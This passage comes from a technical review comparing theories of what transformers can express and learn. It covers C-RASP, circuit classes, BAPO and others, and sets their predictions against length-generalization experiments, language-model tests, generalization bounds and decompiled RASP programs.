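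If a C-RASP program with local and periodic relations solves the task, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is correct at every length up to n. The program gives a solution whose score stays below a fixed bound at every length, so the learner never has to choose one with a much higher score. Only finitely many algorithms score below any given bound, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose a mistake in each of these, only correct algorithms remain.

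They also prove that this class of transformers cannot perform some tasks. The first half of an input of length 2N can affect the second half only through a summary of about log N bits. Copying an arbitrary string requires far more bits, so no C-RASP program can do it.

The networks were trained on lengths up to 50 and tested for generalization at lengths from 101 to 150. The predictions matched the results on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages (languages that a finite automaton can recognize). Networks generalized on the 13 languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the four without one. Predicting success on every language would also have been right on those 13, so the four failures provide most of the evidence from these languages.

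The researchers chose hyperparameters by how well networks did at lengths up to 100, twice the training limit. This favored setups that generalize to longer inputs, so the results show that some training setup generalizes, but a typical one may not.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. For one-layer programs, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that a learner that picks the simplest fitting program needs all strings up to a length proportional to T², where T bounds the numbers in the program. But for programs with two or more layers, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length in general. Such a length still exists, because there are only finitely many programs of each size.

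### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Huang, Yang and colleagues tested mainly their own theory. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven on the same tasks and proved new results wherever a theory had no prediction yet. Six of the theories concern expressivity:

- The *star-free* theory assumes causal hard attention, in which each head reads a single earlier token.
- AC<sup>0</sup> and TC<sup>0</sup> compare transformers with constant-depth circuits.
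- C-RASP counts a task as easy if a program without positional relations solves it.
- MPC, the model of massively parallel computation, counts a task as easy if a constant number of rounds is enough.
- BAPO, the *bounded attention prefix oracle*, splits the input at any point and asks whether a fixed-size summary of the first part, plus a fixed number of selected tokens from it, is enough to compute the answer.

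The seventh theory is average sensitivity, which concerns learnability and applies only to Boolean functions.

The tasks include simple Boolean functions such as majority and parity, reading a symbol at a given position, functions of a few hidden positions, binary addition, nested brackets, k-hop induction and questions about graphs. There were three experiments.

The in-distribution experiment used the four-layer networks of width 256 described earlier, with rotary position encoding. Input sizes ranged from 8 to 256 and training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples. A task counted as easy if at least one run reached 90% normalized accuracy at size 256.

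To test longer inputs, Altabaa and colleagues trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They combined three model sizes, from two layers of width 64 to eight layers of width 256, with nine position encodings, and trained each of the 27 configurations with five seeds, which gave 135 networks per task. To succeed on a task, at least one network had to stay above 90% at every size tested.

The third experiment gave each of five pretrained language models three solved examples and a new problem, with reasoning switched off. At least one model had to reach 90% at size 128.

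The last row of the table is a new baseline that predicts "hard" for every task.

| Theory | Tasks predicted easy | In distribution | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 7 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 8 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC<sup>0</sup> | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
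| TC<sup>0</sup> | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 0 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

In distribution, TC<sup>0</sup> and MPC do worse than the baseline, and AC<sup>0</sup> and BAPO beat it by one task. On longer inputs, C-RASP is the only expressivity theory that beats the baseline. No theory beats it on language models.

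C-RASP's in-distribution lead over the baseline comes from its seven "easy" predictions, six of which were right. This is encouraging but weak evidence, especially since two of the six concern bracket languages and two concern functions of hidden positions.

### Why "hard" predictions held up better

Across the six expressivity theories, 33 of 39 "hard" predictions were right in distribution (85%), compared with 42 of 75 "easy" ones (56%). Part of the gap arises because more tasks turned out to be hard than easy, so calling a random task hard would be right 58% of the time and calling it easy 42%. "Easy" predictions therefore did better than chance, but by a smaller margin than "hard" ones.

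A task is easy only if a suitable network exists and training finds it within the budget. If either condition fails, a prediction that the task is hard comes true, even if the cause is unrelated to the theory, as with parity at eight bits.

Some predictions that a task is easy also go beyond what the theorems behind them prove. Membership in TC<sup>0</sup> means only that a task isn't ruled out. MPC and BAPO place no limit on the computation at each position, so some tasks that are easy in these models are probably too hard for a transformer.

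Transformers can do more than C-RASP programs can, so C-RASP's "hard" predictions don't follow from any limit on transformers. Yet 10 of the 12 were right. C-RASP may be a better description of what is easy to learn than of what transformers can express. Zhou and colleagues intended RASP-L to describe what is easy to learn.

The training budget may also have favoured C-RASP. Four of the tasks the networks failed look learnable with different training. According to Altabaa and colleagues, reading several positions and combining them with "and" or "or" seemed to need only more data. In other experiments, networks followed two and three hops, and labelling every edge made edge existence learnable. If all four tasks became easy at size 256, the scores would change as follows.

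| Theory | Reported score | Score if the four tasks were easy |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 15 |
| AC<sup>0</sup> | 12 | 16 |
| BAPO | 12 | 16 |
| TC<sup>0</sup> and MPC | 10 | 14 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 7 |

This calculation is hypothetical, and some of these tasks might still fail at size 256. But it shows that the ranking depends on the length and quality of training. The scores measure how well each theory predicts the results of this particular training setup.

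The theories' scores also depend on the rule that one successful run is enough to count a task as easy. Under this rule, the parity of a few hidden bits counted as easy even though nearly every run failed on the longer strings, and all seven theories got credit for predicting success.

### Majority and one-hop induction

The star-free theory, AC<sup>0</sup> and BAPO all classify majority as hard, because hard attention can't average over tokens and BAPO's fixed-size summary can't hold a count that grows with the input. But small transformers learned majority at every size and generalized from 32 bits to 256. The theorems about hard attention are still correct, but these networks use softmax attention, which averages easily.

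C-RASP can average but cannot look things up efficiently. Altabaa and colleagues prove this for the task of finding the key that matches an m-bit query. A softmax head can do this with width proportional to m, because the dot product between query and key is highest for an exact match. A C-RASP program needs size of at least order 2<sup>m</sup>/m. Ten-bit keys allow 1,024 possible queries, and a network that only averages has to account for all of them. Altabaa and colleagues observed the same gap in trained networks.

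C-RASP also wrongly predicts that one-hop induction is hard. A C-RASP program can count how often each symbol has followed an "a", but it cannot pick out the most recent "a". Trained networks nevertheless learned the task, and some generalized to longer strings.

The way the test strings were drawn makes this miss less clear. They use four letters with no immediate repeats, so the previous occurrence of a letter is usually close. The chance that it lies more than w positions back is (2/3)<sup>w−1</sup>, or about 6% for w = 8. A network that looks back only eight positions would therefore be right about 94% of the time, enough to pass the 90% threshold at every size. A C-RASP program with local relations can express this rule. (This estimate is not in the paper.)

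Huang, Yang and colleagues tested a similar task, in which the network must check whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b", however far back that symbol is. No C-RASP program can do this, even with local and periodic relations, and their networks did not generalize. Testing one-hop induction on strings with long gaps between repeats would show whether the networks of Altabaa and colleagues can find the most recent match at any distance.

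### Positions and longer inputs

None of the position encodings tested generalized to longer inputs on every task. Sinusoidal encodings, which add a fixed pattern of waves to the token vectors, generalized when the task was to read a given position. Relative encodings, which give attention the distance between two tokens, generalized on one-hop induction. On unbounded nesting with one type of bracket, only a network without position encoding generalized.

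These results fit the constructions. Reading position 12 requires identifying the token at that position, and finding a recent match requires distances between tokens. The bracket program only counts, so position vectors that were absent from training can only interfere.

Transformers learned bracket nesting in one experiment but not in another. Networks with rotary encoding failed even when trained directly on 128 or 256 bracket pairs. A network without position encoding, trained on at most 32 pairs, worked at 256. In this case, the choice of architecture helped more than training at the target length.

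Standard C-RASP theory covers only transformers with no position encoding or with a learned vector for each position, and its predictions for the two differ. For example, checking whether a string of a's has even length requires a periodic relation, so the theory guarantees generalization with learned positions but not without position encoding. The theory can't be used to choose among the rotary and relative encodings that Altabaa and colleagues tested.

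All the theories appear to fail on bounded nesting. They classify it as easy, and networks of every size learned it in distribution, but none generalized to strings of 256 bracket pairs. But the scoring is much stricter for brackets than for majority. Each 256-pair string requires 513 predictions, and a single mistake makes the whole string wrong. To get 90% of strings right, a network can make only about one mistake in 4,900 predictions, if mistakes are independent. For majority, it can make roughly one in 20, after correcting for chance. Accuracy per prediction would show whether the networks lost track of the nesting or made only rare mistakes.

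### Pretrained language models

The five language models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models were already available when the study came out in October 2026. Without reasoning, the five models reliably solved only two kinds of task at size 128: checking whether all bits are 1 and checking whether an edge exists. They failed on majority and on reading a given position, both of which small transformers learned.

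The small networks and the language models faced somewhat different problems. For the small networks, each address was a single token whose position they could learn, but the language models had to match a written number to an item in a long list. The small networks also had thousands of examples of one task, while the language models had three. The failures therefore don't establish a limit of the transformer architecture.

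With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. This is consistent with the theories, because they all describe a single pass through the network. But their "hard" predictions are of little use for predicting what a user will see from a model that can write out its steps.

### How many examples, and how long

Two 2026 papers add a learner to the theory to calculate how much data a construction needs. Both use the learner described earlier, which draws random weights until they fit all the training examples. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues apply their bound to balanced brackets. Their program has nine variables, and each uses two coordinates, so the constructed network needs a width of only 18 plus a constant.

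The bound covers only new examples from the training distribution. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also cover longer inputs. They consider transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding, which behave like automata that never return to a state once they have left it. To compare a trained network with the correct one, they build an automaton that reads a string and detects whether the two networks disagree on it. If the longest path through this automaton has C steps, two networks that agree on all strings up to length C agree on every string.

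Suppose the correct network answers yes once it has seen an "a" and later a "b", while the learned one also waits for another "a". The string "ab" exposes the difference, but no single letter does. More complicated differences may need a particular sequence of C letters to appear in order. In a random string over s letters, each letter is the required one with probability at least 1/s, so a string of length K is informative with probability at least

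$$a_C(K)=\Pr\!\left[\text{Binomial}\!\left(K,\tfrac1s\right)\ge C\right].$$

The bound on the error is proportional to 1/(N·a<sub>C</sub>(K)) for N training strings. With two letters and C = 10, a<sub>C</sub>(K) is about 0.001 for K = 10 and 0.59 for K = 20, so doubling the length reduces the required number of strings by a factor of about 600. Going from 20 to 40 reduces it by only another factor of 1.7. In the experiments too, using a fixed number of tokens for longer training strings can work better than using them for more strings.

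These results apply to a weaker class of transformers than C-RASP describes. Fixed-precision transformers cannot implement the balanced-bracket program, for the same reason that they cannot compute majority. C can also be very large, since the proven limits on it grow exponentially with head size or with depth and alphabet size.

Another approach is to study which functions a random transformer is likely to compute. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* concludes that outputting the first bit of a long enough string is unlearnable, like parity, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Flipping any one of a few hidden bits also always changes their parity, which may help explain why so few runs learned that task. But a C-RASP program can output the first bit by marking the position where the number of tokens so far is one, so the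 theorem by Huang, Yang and colleagues guarantees that their learner generalizes on this task. The two theories assume different learners, and neither learner is ordinary gradient descent.

### Infinitely wide transformers

In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) study what training favours when expressivity is not a limit. An infinitely wide transformer can approximate any function, so if it fails to learn one, the cause must be training.

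They say that a transformer *captures* a task if it learns the task at sizes up to some T<sub>0</sub> and then needs only a few extra examples for larger sizes, with the number for size T growing no faster than log(T/T<sub>0</sub>). This is more lenient than requiring perfect generalization, but it allows too few examples to learn the task from scratch at each size.

The main argument uses an algorithm that estimates the output of a trained, infinitely wide network in time that grows like T³. If the network captured a task, this algorithm would solve most instances of it in about that time. The network therefore cannot capture a task that no algorithm can solve that fast, even on most instances. With a further assumption about how quickly large finite networks approach the infinite limit, the bound falls to about T².

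In Davidovich and Ringel's experiments, transformers learned induction, sorting and string matching, all of which need little computation. They did not learn to parse with a context-free grammar, a failure the stricter bound predicts. They also failed to learn shortest paths and maximum flow, which both bounds allow. Davidovich and Ringel point out that the bounds never guarantee success.

### Programs recovered from trained networks

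The strongest case for using constructions as a guide comes from looking inside networks that generalize. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small trained transformers into a version of RASP. The first translation reproduces the network exactly if layer normalization acts like a fixed linear map, but it can be exponentially long. They then remove parts that have no causal effect on the output and replace learned matrices with simple operations where they can. They count a program as faithful if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

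For networks that generalized to longer inputs, this often produced a short, readable program. The programs computed majority from symbol frequencies, copied strings with induction heads and tracked bounded nesting by counting brackets. So for some tasks the network runs the short program, which is more than Zhou and colleagues claimed. This finding, the matches on 25 tasks and the effects of changing the format of addition and parity are good evidence that the existence of a short program predicts generalization when training fits the data well.

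The method failed to produce such programs for networks that did not generalize. This fits the conjecture, but it is weaker evidence because the method might have missed programs in those networks. The linear approximation of layer normalization tends to hold better in networks that generalize.

### When a short program is not enough

The conjecture starts from a network that has already learned its training data. The objection to relying on constructions is that learning this data is often the difficult part. Abbe and colleagues don't expect a short RASP program to make a task easy to learn, because a large network with random weights starts by mixing many computations chaotically. Training has to build on partial improvements, and the length of the program doesn't show whether any exist. The idealized learners avoid this problem by assuming a perfect fit to the training data.

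In *Learnability of Autoregressive Transformers*, Hong (2025) tested whether simpler programs are easier to learn. Hong generated RASP-L programs automatically, kept the shortest one for each function and trained networks on 137 of the resulting tasks. Program depth had no visible relation to total training loss, Hong's measure of difficulty. The type of operation mattered more. Tasks with attention-like operations had an average total loss of 2.83, compared with 1.83 for the others, of which there were only 12.

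This counts against simplicity as a guide to learning speed, but not against the RASP-L conjecture, because Hong didn't test inputs longer than those in training. The networks also reached nearly perfect accuracy on every task, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal differences. Hong identified the shortest programs using inputs of at most five symbols but trained the networks on sequences of 21 to 30. Programs that agree on the short inputs can differ on longer ones, so some of them may not have been the shortest for the task the network had to learn.

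Hong's generator could still test the conjecture better than the existing benchmarks do. Zhou and colleagues and Huang, Yang and colleagues mostly used tasks whose difficulty was already known from earlier experiments. Generating tasks automatically would avoid that selection. An experimenter could find the shortest program on longer inputs, predict which tasks networks will generalize on, and then train each network until it fits its data. Reporting separately how many networks never fit their data would show how often the conjecture applies.
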